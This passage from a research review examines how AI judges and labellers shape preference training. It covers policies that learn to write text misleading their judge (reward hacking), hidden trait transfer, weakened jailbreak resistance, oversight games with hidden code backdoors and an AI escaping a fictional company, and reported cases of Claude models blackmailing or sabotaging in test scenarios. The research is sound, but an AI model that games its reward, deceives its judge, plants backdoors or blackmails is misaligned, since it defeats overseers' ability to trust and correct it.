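| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose |
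| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose |
| 4B, reasoning, trained only on the gold judge's scores | 85.1 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, trained only on the gold judge's scores | 86.0 | Fell |

The judge with the highest agreement was among those that failed. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differed by less than a point in agreement, yet the policies trained with them had opposite outcomes. Among judges that did not reason, larger ones produced policies that peaked higher and declined later, but none prevented the decline. Adding a drift penalty when training with the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it either.

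Training an 8-billion-parameter judge on longer reasoning from the gold judge raised its average from 43 to 982 tokens per judgement and its agreement from 79.9 to 89.3. Policies trained with the judge that reasoned most briefly exploited its errors most. With the smallest reasoning judge, at 1.7 billion parameters, the policy's gold score peaked higher than with its non-reasoning counterpart but still fell afterwards. An off-the-shelf Qwen3-4B that reasoned but had no training from the gold judge brought little improvement.

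The gold scores climbed slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, but the rise did not reflect better answers. When Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from the most successful policy, they found that it was no longer answering the requests. It had learned to write text that misled the judge giving the reward, and the same text misled gpt-oss-120b. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn against such responses did not solve the problem.

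The method also worked on a judge from another company. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this 8-billion-parameter Llama policy scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

So the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge may not have trained a more useful policy than the 14-billion-parameter one, even though its policy got a higher gold score. The smaller judge had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and may have acquired the same weaknesses, a risk that Gao and colleagues raised about similar reward models. The falling gold scores are easier to interpret because they show that policies were exploiting errors that the gold judge did not make.

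Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that reasoning had the opposite effect. They trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to choose the better of two stories, then used them in online DPO. The gold judge was a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit users' votes on stories. At every size, judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed test than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered immediately produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating. Their average lead was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of the time.

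The two studies may conflict less than they appear to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges only on the gold judge's verdicts, and judges trained this way also failed in the study by Liu and colleagues. In both studies, the judges that did best in training worked most like the gold judge. In Liu's study, the gold judge reasoned and the successful judges copied its reasoning, while in Raychev's, both the gold judge and the successful judges answered immediately. The advantage may therefore come partly from resembling the gold judge, rather than from whether a judge reasons.

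A small check supports that doubt. When a different Qwen3 model compared the best policies trained with each kind of judge, the policy trained with the judge that answered immediately won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to even. The gold rating also did not reflect a serious loss of variety. In one run with a judge that answered immediately, 94% of the highest-rated policy's stories opened with the same line.

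The benefit of a larger judge was clearer. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judges that answered immediately, the peak gold rating was 1488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1549 with 8 billion and 1719 with 14 billion. A larger judge can therefore help even when the current one is already bigger than the policy. Among reasoning judges, however, the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

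Further training could make a judge more accurate but less useful for training a policy. Raychev and colleagues saved copies of one reasoning judge as its accuracy on the fixed test rose from 59.7% to 82.3%. The copy with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the final copy.

### The judge's own skill or its gap to the policy?

In mathematics, a known answer can replace a gold judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The only reward was a judge's confidence that the solution was correct. The judge received the problem and the solution but not the known answer, and replied without reasoning first. Wang tested 12 pairings of policy and judge, with two to four runs of each.

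Wang set a threshold for each judge at which it accepted 80% of correct solutions before training. The "fooled fraction" measures how far training wore down the judge's resistance to wrong solutions:

$$h = \frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0}$$

Here $F_0$ is the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted before training, and $F$ is the share it accepted later. A fooled fraction of 0 means no change, and 1 means the judge accepted every wrong solution. For example, Qwen2.5-3B accepted 26.5% of the smaller policy's wrong solutions before training and 86% after 100 to 150 steps, which gives a fooled fraction of about 0.81.

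The table shows results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, which solved 33% of held-out problems before training. The AUC column gives the chance that the judge, before training, scored a random correct solution above a random wrong one.

| Judge | AUC | Wrong solutions accepted, before → after | Fooled fraction | Problems solved after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 0.975 | 9% |
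| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 0.816 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 0.374 | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% → 91% | 0.834 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% → 76% | 0.673 | 30% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 43% → 99% | 0.989 | 2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 27% → 89% | 0.853 | 21% |

Within each family, the larger judge held up better. But judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.37 to 0.85, so size alone is a poor predictor across families. Their AUCs before training differed by less than 0.06, so a small difference in accuracy preceded a large one after training.

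Most of the solutions that the judges wrongly accepted were fluent and confident but contained an ordinary mistake. Qwen2.5-7B accepted one in which the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Someone skimming a sample of the policy's output would see nothing unusual in such a solution.

Wrong solutions that fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge rarely fooled Llama 3.2 3B, but some that fooled the larger Qwen judges also fooled Llama. A second judge from another model family may therefore catch some of the wrong solutions that the first accepts, although Wang did not train policies against two judges at once.

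No pairing raised the policy's average accuracy on held-out problems by more than 4 percentage points at any stage. To test whether the judges limited the gains, Wang repeated the training using the known answers, instead of a judge, to give the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 points after 150 steps. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judges. The judges do seem to have caused its losses, because its accuracy fell to 9% with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge but stayed near its starting level with the known answers.

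Accuracy during training was misleading. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the solutions the policy wrote during training became more accurate for a while. Wang checked four of these cases and found that accuracy rose mainly because the policy's random samples had moved closer to its single most likely answer, which was hardly more accurate than before.

Wang also asked whether a judge's resistance depends on its own skill or on how much more capable it is than the policy. A good judge could stay useful as policies improve if its own skill is what matters, but developers would need ever better judges if it's the gap. A mathematical model of oversight that relies on the capability gap points to the second possibility, as does the claim in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy.

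To separate the two explanations, Wang defined the gap as

$$\text{gap} = \operatorname{logit}(\text{judge's AUC}) - \operatorname{logit}(\text{policy's accuracy}), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(x) = \log\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The smaller policy with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a gap of 2.40, and the larger policy with the more skilled 7-billion-parameter judge had a gap of 1.49. Despite the larger gap, the fooled fraction reached one half about 3.5 times sooner with the 3-billion-parameter judge. If the gap determined how quickly a judge was fooled, reaching that point should have taken at least as long with the smaller judge. A second comparison, also chosen in advance, gave the same result with a smaller difference.

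Across all 12 pairings, the judge's AUC had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the fooled fraction, compared with −0.30 for the gap. This suggests that the judge's own skill is the better predictor, but the evidence is not conclusive. With only two policies, the gap is the judge's AUC on a different scale, minus one of two constants, so the two measures rank the judges identically within each policy. Only comparisons across the two policies can distinguish the measures. The 95% interval for the difference between the correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00, and it is probably too narrow because the pairings share judges and policies and are not independent.

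The design also barely tests judges weaker than the policy. Only one judge, Qwen3-0.6B, was smaller than the policy it scored, and it solved almost as many problems as the policy (58.5% against 61%). Its results gave no evidence of a gap effect, but the judge Wang compared it with already had a fooled fraction of 0.965, which left almost no room for a worse result.

### Predicting which errors a policy will exploit

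A judge's error matters only if the policy writes the kind of response that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this idea into a forecast. For each type of bad response, they multiplied the rate at which the starting policy produced it by the rate at which the judge accepted it. With 256 responses per training step, the expected number of wrongly rewarded responses per step is

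$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times (\text{rate produced}) \times (\text{rate accepted})$$

If the policy writes one type of bad response 4% of the time and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the exposure is about 6. If the policy writes another type only 0.3% of the time, the exposure is about 0.7, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time. Training is therefore expected to exploit the first type.

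The researchers tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, seven judges and 14 types of empty or meaningless answer to mathematics problems. Unlike Wang's judges, these could see the correct answer. The policy by itself wrote only 19 such answers in about 175,000 responses, so the researchers added examples to its SFT data in varying amounts. In the 12 runs of the main experiment that led to exploitation, the type with the highest exposure always came first, while the type that the judge accepted most often came first in only six.

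Six further runs included only two types of bad answer, chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler forecasts predicted different winners. Exposure was again right every time. It predicted what happened afterwards less reliably, because a type that the judge accepted more often sometimes took over later.

Exposure can also explain why a more accurate judge may be easier to exploit. One fine-tuned judge was right on 97.9% of the policy's ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the original model it was fine-tuned from. Yet on hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original model in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted two kinds of meaningless answer on more than 60% of problems, while the original model accepted them on 13% and 37%. Such answers are rare among the policy's ordinary ones, so a standard accuracy test would not find the weakness.

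Larger judges were not always more reliable either. Qwen3.6-35B, a 2026 model with 35 billion parameters, rejected nearly all the meaningless answers but accepted one of them on 85% of problems. xVerify-0.5B, a small model trained to check answers, accepted each one on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. For tasks with a definite answer, a developer may gain more from a small judge trained for the purpose than from a larger general one.

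Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. GRPO compares each response with others to the same prompt, so an undeserved reward has more effect when few other responses earn one. For a group of eight in which the judge accepts a share $q$, the push towards each accepted response is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Early in training, the judges that proved vulnerable accepted about a fifth of responses on hard problems, which gives a push of about 1.9, and nearly two thirds on easy problems, which gives about 0.7. A policy often has the most to learn on the hardest prompts, so a weak judge carries the most risk there.

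The method covers only errors that someone has already thought to test for, and it was tested on one small policy with planted bad habits. A fluent solution with a wrong sum, like those in Wang's experiment, belongs to none of the 14 types. But the check takes little compute compared with training, since it needs only a few thousand samples from the starting policy and a test of the judge on each known type of bad answer. A developer could run it on an open-weight judge and a frontier one before choosing between them.

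## Is the loss larger for safety and values than for general usefulness?

The loss can be larger for safety and values than for general usefulness, but the labeller's capability explains only part of it. In the few experiments that measure both safety and usefulness, preference data that made a policy more useful also tended to make it easier to misuse, whether weak or strong models had supplied the data. Labels about values also reflect the labeller's own leanings, which can differ between two equally capable models.

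Most comparisons of labellers test knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. The Tülu 3 comparison of five judges included one safety score among its twelve benchmarks, and the policies differed on it by only 1.2 points. Honesty is even harder to assess. The usual benchmark, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, which is weak evidence of whether it admits mistakes or misleads a user. The five judges' policies scored almost the same on TruthfulQA, but in the delta learning experiments GPT-4o's labels led to clearly higher scores than the size rule's.

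### Recognising harm

In 2022, Bai and colleagues tested how well models of different sizes could pick the more helpful, honest or harmless of two responses. They used 438 comparisons, about half from an earlier set on which models already scored well over 90%. The rest were new, harder and mostly about subtle harms, including cases where a harmless and helpful answer should be chosen over an evasive one.

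Accuracy rose with model size. Reasoning before answering helped the larger models considerably, and averaging over five rounds of reasoning helped a little more. The trend suggested that prompted models with more than 52 billion parameters would match preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Current open-weight models are well past that level.

Bai and colleagues also asked models to judge whether the assistant had behaved harmfully in 254 conversations, and to sort 287 harmful ones into nine types. Larger models again did better. But the 254 conversations were all ones that two people had both rated as either extremely harmful or not harmful at all, so the result on that set is weak evidence about borderline cases.

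Newer results don't suggest that small models are unusually bad at labelling safety data. Hossain and colleagues found a much smaller accuracy gap between frontier and small judges on safety pairs than on RewardBench, though noise in the safety labels may have hidden part of the gap on safety pairs.

The definition of "harmless" can also change the result. In Bai and colleagues' earlier project, crowdworkers chose the more harmless response, which probably rewarded evasive answers. For the 2022 evaluation, the team told crowdworkers to prefer responses that explained an objection over ones that dodged the question. The policy trained on AI labels then beat the one trained on the older human labels, partly because the new instructions favoured the behaviour that the AI labels had encouraged.

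### When usefulness rises and safety falls

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports six safety evaluations of the policies that Geng and colleagues trained on pairs of small models' responses. Three test whether a policy refuses unsafe requests, and three test whether it resists jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around those refusals. The table compares the averages with the general scores over 11 benchmarks. Higher is better in every column.

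| Preference data | General usefulness | Refusal of unsafe requests | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 | 96.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 96.1 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| Tülu 3 data (strong writers, GPT-4o as ranker) | 63.0 | 95.6 | 79.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 96.3 | 74.7 |

Refusals hardly changed, but resistance to jailbreaks fell with all four datasets, even the Tülu 3 data, which came from strong models. It fell most where usefulness rose most. Still, data from the best pair of small models matched the Tülu 3 data on usefulness but did 4.4 points worse on jailbreaks, a loss that the general average doesn't show.

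The researchers suggest that the best small pair taught the policy to resist jailbreaks less well. Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the chosen responses, resists only 57.6% of them, while the smaller model that wrote the rejected responses resists 71.1%. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.2 3B resists jailbreaks better than the 1B model, yet the policy trained on that pair still lost 8 points. The researchers also suspect that the Tülu 3 prompts, which all four datasets share, may not bring out useful differences in safety. A developer who ranks responses by model size should therefore check that the larger model is also safer.

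### Pairs the policy writes itself

For safety training, using responses from a stronger model can be worse than using only the model's own responses. Wang, Chen and colleagues (*More is Less*, 2025) gave six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters the same SFT, then built preference pairs for 10,000 safety-related prompts in several ways. After DPO, they sent each policy 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a jailbreaking test. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table shows the share of successful attacks, so lower is better.

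| Chosen and rejected responses | Average of six policies | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen response over the policy's own | 57% | 31–69% |
| Larger open-weight model's response over the policy's own | 55% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o's response over the policy's own | 54% | 30–66% |
| Best over worst from the six small models | 28% | 3–45% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best over worst from 11 models, including GPT-4o | 22% | 4–39% |
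| Best over worst of the policy's own responses | 14% | 1–29% |

When the researchers used similar methods on general prompts, each policy's average over five knowledge and reasoning benchmarks varied by at most 2 points. A developer who looked only at those benchmarks would see no reason to prefer any one method.

The three worst methods share a shortcut. The policy never wrote the chosen response, so it could satisfy DPO by learning to sound like whoever did. With GPT-4o's responses, the training loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could separate chosen from rejected responses almost perfectly. Obvious cues don't explain the shortcut. For pairs with human-chosen responses, matching average length lowered the attack rate only from 51% to 49%, and removing formatting marks or matching relevance to the prompt didn't help either.

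The headline comparison also changes both who wrote the responses and whether they were ranked for safety. In the best method, a reward model picked the safest and least safe responses, while in the three worst, nobody checked which response was safer. The four methods that don't fix who writes the chosen response test strong writers more fairly. Adding GPT-4o and four larger open-weight models to the pool of six small ones lowered the average attack rate from 28% to 22%, so strong writers helped when a ranker chose among their responses. All six policies still did best with their own responses.

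That last result depends on how attack success is measured. Wang and colleagues also counted an attack as successful whenever the answer contained no standard refusal phrase. By that measure, the average attack success rate was 54% for self-written pairs and 36% for the pool of 11 models. An answer can be harmless without a standard refusal phrase, so GPT-4o's ratings are probably more informative, but the advantage of self-written pairs is less certain than the table suggests.

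### Leanings that come from the base model

A labeller's skill at ranking responses doesn't determine which one it prefers when both are acceptable. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) studied reward models built on Llama and Gemma, two open-weight model families. The researchers had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a response to a prompt, then used psycholinguistic tools to classify the highest- and lowest-scoring words by the values associated with them.

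The two model families had different value biases. The researchers traced these biases to the word probabilities of the underlying instruction-trained models, and ultimately to those of the pretrained models. They then trained their own reward models on the different base models, controlling for the source and amount of preference data, and the biases persisted. Replacing one labeller with another of equal accuracy can therefore change the values a policy learns. Because these errors are systematic, extra labels from the same model won't average them out.

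Relatedness between judge and student also affects measurements of values. Judges favour students trained on text the judges wrote, and Li and colleagues found that this preference leakage is stronger for smaller students and on subjective questions. Both conditions hold when the model that wrote a small policy's training data also evaluates its character.

### Traits hidden in labels

A labeller can pass on a trait through training data unrelated to that trait. In the original experiments on this "subliminal learning" (Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a model prompted to love an animal wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists sometimes came to favour the same animal. The effect was reliable with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also appeared in the open-weight Qwen 2.5 7B. Later work found it in Gemma 3 4B. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes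 the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, so it may depend on how developers train the policy.

In those experiments the labeller wrote the training text. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether a labeller can pass on a trait just by ranking responses. A neutral copy of Qwen 2.5 7B wrote five number lists for each prompt. A second copy, the judge, calculated how much more likely each list became when the judge's own prompt gave it a love of cats. The list with the largest increase became the chosen response, and the one with the smallest became the rejected response.

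DPO on these pairs raised the student's preference for cats by 5.5 points compared with a control, and DPO on the reversed pairs lowered it by 7.9 points. SFT on the chosen lists alone raised it by only 0.9 points. A second round of labelling and training strengthened the effect in some cases. The effect was weakest for pandas. Magistrali and colleagues measured preferences only through multiple-choice questions. They also selected pairs purely by the judge's bias, whereas an ordinary judge also responds to quality.

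*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) extended the test to a judge that scores responses throughout GRPO training. The students were Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, and each judge was a copy of the student's own starting model, prompted or fine-tuned to prefer one animal. The student wrote invented words or numbers, and its reward was the probability the judge assigned to them. Kim and Choi paired each run with one whose judge preferred a different animal, and measured the difference between the two students.

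The researchers tested 48 settings, combining two students, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of text and six pairs of animals. In 17 of them, the student moved towards its judge's preferred animal at a 5% false-discovery rate. The effect disappeared in the two settings where they tested removing only the part of the reward on which the paired judges differed.

The preference passed to the student through small quirks in the scores. Judges slightly favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and they favoured larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal in their prompt. Such a quirk affects the student only if making the favoured strings more likely also makes the animal's name more likely, which depends on the student's internal structure.

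That dependence probably explains why other judges had no detectable effect. Judges from the other model family did not pass on the preference in any of the 46 usable settings. Judges with 8 billion parameters did not pass it on in any of the 16 combinations, even when they came from the student's own family. Their scores still reflected the preference, but on different strings. On this evidence, a labeller built from the policy's own starting model is more likely to pass on a hidden trait than a larger model or one from another family.

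The effects were small. The largest raised the odds of one animal's name over the other's by about 18% compared with the paired run, and the animals named in sampled answers shifted in only two settings. Kim and Choi also tested judges prompted to love being rude, harsh or persuasive, in 12 settings. By the end of training, the student had moved towards the judge's disposition in four settings and away from it in two. Where the student's choices about its own manner moved in the judge's direction, they shifted by at most one percentage point. An ordinary judge rates quality instead of reporting how likely a text is, so the effect could be even smaller in practice.

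### Labelling against a written constitution

Written rules can replace some of a labeller's leanings. The labeller in Constitutional AI worked from 16 principles, and Bai and colleagues found that using all of them, instead of the same one for every label, made the preference model more robust. When the trained models became preachy, rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

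The labels still needed correction. After reasoning, the labeller almost always gave its choice a probability near 100%, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. The team got better results by limiting these probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) tested how much a written constitution improves the judgments of the same model. Without one, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people about the desirability of robot behaviour 83.6% of the time in a normal setting and 33.6% in an adversarial one, for an average of 58.6%. With the best of 339 constitutions, the average rose to 84.3%. The adversarial score must have at least doubled, because it would be 68.6% even if the normal score were 100%. The comparison exaggerates the benefit somewhat, because the model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question.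 The best constitution was also about 300,000 characters long, which may be too expensive to include with every label.

To test whether a clear text lets a weaker model label well, researchers need to keep the text fixed and vary the labeller. The closest tests use rubrics instead of constitutions. On the medical rubrics used by Mahmoud and colleagues, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b agreed with a frontier panel almost as often as the closed GPT-5 did. GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed with it much less often, so the written criteria did not make up for a weak judge.

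Rubric criteria are easier to apply than a modern constitution. For some criteria, a labeller only has to check whether an answer mentions a particular fact. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and states that it plays a crucial role in training. It is 20,000 words long, according to an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026). To apply it, a labeller has to find the relevant passages and weigh them against each other, so strong results on rubrics may not carry over to constitutions.

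### Character training with open models

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) showed in *Open Character Training* that an open-weight model can teach a character from a short constitution. They wrote 11 constitutions of about ten first-person statements each, for characters ranging from loving to deliberately malicious. The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts with the constitution in its context, and its answers became the chosen responses. The rejected responses came from the student, a model with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which answered without the constitution.

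After DPO, the student wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself as further training data. SFT on this text made the character more stable. In one test, the conversation opened with an answer from the original model, and a classifier tried to recognise the intended character in the trained model's next reply. The classifier's F1 score rose from 0.79 to 0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A small model can therefore write some of the training data itself once a larger one has established the character.

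The training also made the three students more alike, even though they started from different base models. The average correlation between their rankings of about 150 traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. GLM 4.5 Air taught all three students and also judged which traits they expressed, so some of this agreement may reflect the teacher's style.

Maiya and colleagues report little effect on general capabilities, but Qwen 2.5 7B's score on TruthfulQA, which is relevant to honesty, fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with a constitution that called for candour and ethical behaviour, and to 47.4 with the loving constitution. The other two student models' scores changed by 3 points or less.

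*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses the student's own starting model as the teacher, instead of a stronger model. The teacher has the constitution in its prompt, and the student learns to behave the same way without seeing the constitution. Neither study compares teachers of different strength under the same constitution, so neither shows how much a frontier teacher would add.

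### Which safety data generalises

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) studied what Anthropic's safety data should contain. Claude models wrote the main chat datasets, so the experiments don't compare strong and weak labellers. The paper tested models in fictional scenarios where an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them.

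Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaved well lowered the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. Filtering the examples with Anthropic's preference model instead of a prompted judge worked even less well, and the researchers think the preference model was a poor guide to good behaviour in such scenarios. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

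A very different dataset, in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, achieved the same improvement with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. It also produced the best score on a broader automated audit, where training on scenarios like those in the test had not improved behaviour. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

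Kutasov and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write the advice data because the larger Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to remove. The policy was also Claude Sonnet 4, so it improved without a stronger labeller. In the last and most important step, the model reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the response. Without that rewrite, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, close to where it had started. Rewriting is also the task in which small models do the most damage, so using a weaker labeller would probably be most harmful at this step.

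## Can a less capable supervisor train a more capable model?

A less capable supervisor can train a model that outperforms it, as experiments on text classification, chess and mathematics have shown. But the trained model usually performs worse than it would have if trained on correct labels. In the best-known study, this gap was largest in predicting which responses people prefer, the skill closest to the labelling that alignment depends on.

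A developer can often replace a weak labeller with a stronger one, but not when the model in training is the most capable one available. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a project at Google DeepMind, predicts that each generation of models will supply the training reward for the next. Researchers call the problem of supervising models that are hard to evaluate directly "scalable oversight".

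Plans for scalable oversight tend to assume that judging an answer is easier than producing it, that the trained model won't copy its supervisor's mistakes, and that the stronger model can help the supervisor enough to make up for the supervisor's weakness. Each assumption holds in some experiments and fails in others.

### Is judging easier than doing?

Checking a finished crossword takes less skill than solving it. If the same is true of the work AI models do, a supervisor could check the work of a model that is better at doing it.

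*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measured how this advantage changes as models improve. Language models played four games, each between an overseer and an opponent. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a secret killer among them. In Debate, a judge decides between two models arguing for different answers to a question. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a flaw the opponent has hidden in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company.

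The researchers gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one as overseer ($E_G$) and one as opponent ($E_H$). As in chess, the ratings predict how often the overseer wins:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

An overseer has a 50% chance of winning if its rating equals its opponent's, and a 9% chance if its rating is 400 points lower. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat while the model was too weak to play, then rise in a straight line as general ability increased, and level off once the model had mastered the game.

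In Mafia, both ratings rose with general ability, but the overseer's rose faster. In Debate and Wargames, the overseer's rating rose while the opponent's stayed roughly flat. The opponent gained more than the overseer from extra ability only in Backdoor Code. Stronger models scored higher there because their backdoors worked more often, but their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those from weaker models.

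When the opponent's rating is flat, the result of a game depends on the overseer's own ability and hardly at all on the gap between the two models. That fits Wang's tentative finding that a judge's own skill predicts its resistance to hacking better than the gap does. But Engels and colleagues only prompted their models to deceive and did not train them against the overseer.

For some tasks, judging an answer is nearly as hard as producing one. In the mathematics experiments at Google DeepMind, the judge had to decide whether a solution's final answer was correct. Finding a flaw in the reasoning wasn't enough, because flawed reasoning can still reach the right answer, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself. This helps explain why small judges do worst on questions with a definite answer when they have no reference answer to compare with.

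### How much a stronger student recovers

A supervisor that judges poorly may still be useful if its labels show a stronger model which of its existing abilities to use. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues tested this idea at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They reasoned that a model that can write complicated code can probably also judge whether the code does what the user asked, so the supervisor only has to draw out that ability.

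They first trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels for a task. The supervisor then labelled new examples, and a larger model, the student, trained on those labels. Finally, the researchers trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could do. They called it weak-to-strong generalization when the student outperformed its supervisor, and measured its extent by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

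$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 70%, and a copy of the student trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the copy. A student that does no better than its supervisor has recovered none of it.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. On 22 text classification datasets, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size.

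Students did much worse at reward modelling, which the researchers tested on the preference data used for ChatGPT. They usually recovered only about 10% of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling, and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. If the supervisor were 65% accurate and the ceiling 75%, a typical student would reach about 66%. Burns and colleagues left open why students did worse on this task.

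Two changes to training helped. One was a loss term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. On text classification, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The other, used for reward modelling, was to first train the student to predict the text of the responses, without labels showing which ones people had preferred. This raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points. Also stopping training at the best moment brought PGR to 30–40%, but finding that moment required the correct labels.

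In these experiments, Burns and colleagues measured only the reward models' accuracy. They did not train a policy against them, so the results don't show how well the reward models would resist reward hacking. Tao and Li did train policies, and labels from their small model worked about as well as human labels for policies up to 100 times that model's size.

### Which mistakes the student inherits

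Students in the OpenAI experiments copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, a perfect student would agree with it 70% of the time. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which means the students were repeating errors.

Copying also increased during training. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best point would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 in text classification. With unlimited data, a student trained only to match the labels should eventually match the mistakes too, and the PGR would fall to zero.

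Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, but Burns and colleagues warn that their setup may make the method look better than it is. Their students had little practice at predicting a small language model's errors, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, including their errors. The students had also probably seen similar tasks during pretraining, which may have made their knowledge easier to draw out than superhuman knowledge would be.

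Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, worked out which errors get through in a simplified setting. The labels are numbers, and the student can only combine a fixed set of features. Training passes on the part of the supervisor's error that those features can represent and filters out the rest. Measured as mean squared errors, this gives

$$\text{supervisor's error} = I + U, \qquad \text{student's error} = A + I$$

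where $I$ is the part that the student inherits, $U$ is the part that it filters out, and $A$ is the error that it would make even with perfect labels. The student does better than its supervisor whenever $U$ is larger than $A$.

Two supervisors with the same total error can therefore train very different students. In Li and Cai's example, the supervisor's error is 5 in both cases and $A$ is 2.

| Case | Inherited error ($I$) | Filtered error ($U$) | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
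|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the error is filtered | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Most of the error is inherited | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

In the first case the student improves on its supervisor, and in the second it does worse. The student would probably inherit a preference for long answers, because any language model can represent length. An erratic reaction to rare combinations of words might be harder for it to reproduce. The result refines the distinction between random and systematic labelling mistakes, because in this model a systematic mistake does no lasting harm if the student cannot represent it.

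It may also help explain why the most accurate judges have not always trained the best policies. Among supervisors that Li and Cai constructed, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they followed a pattern.

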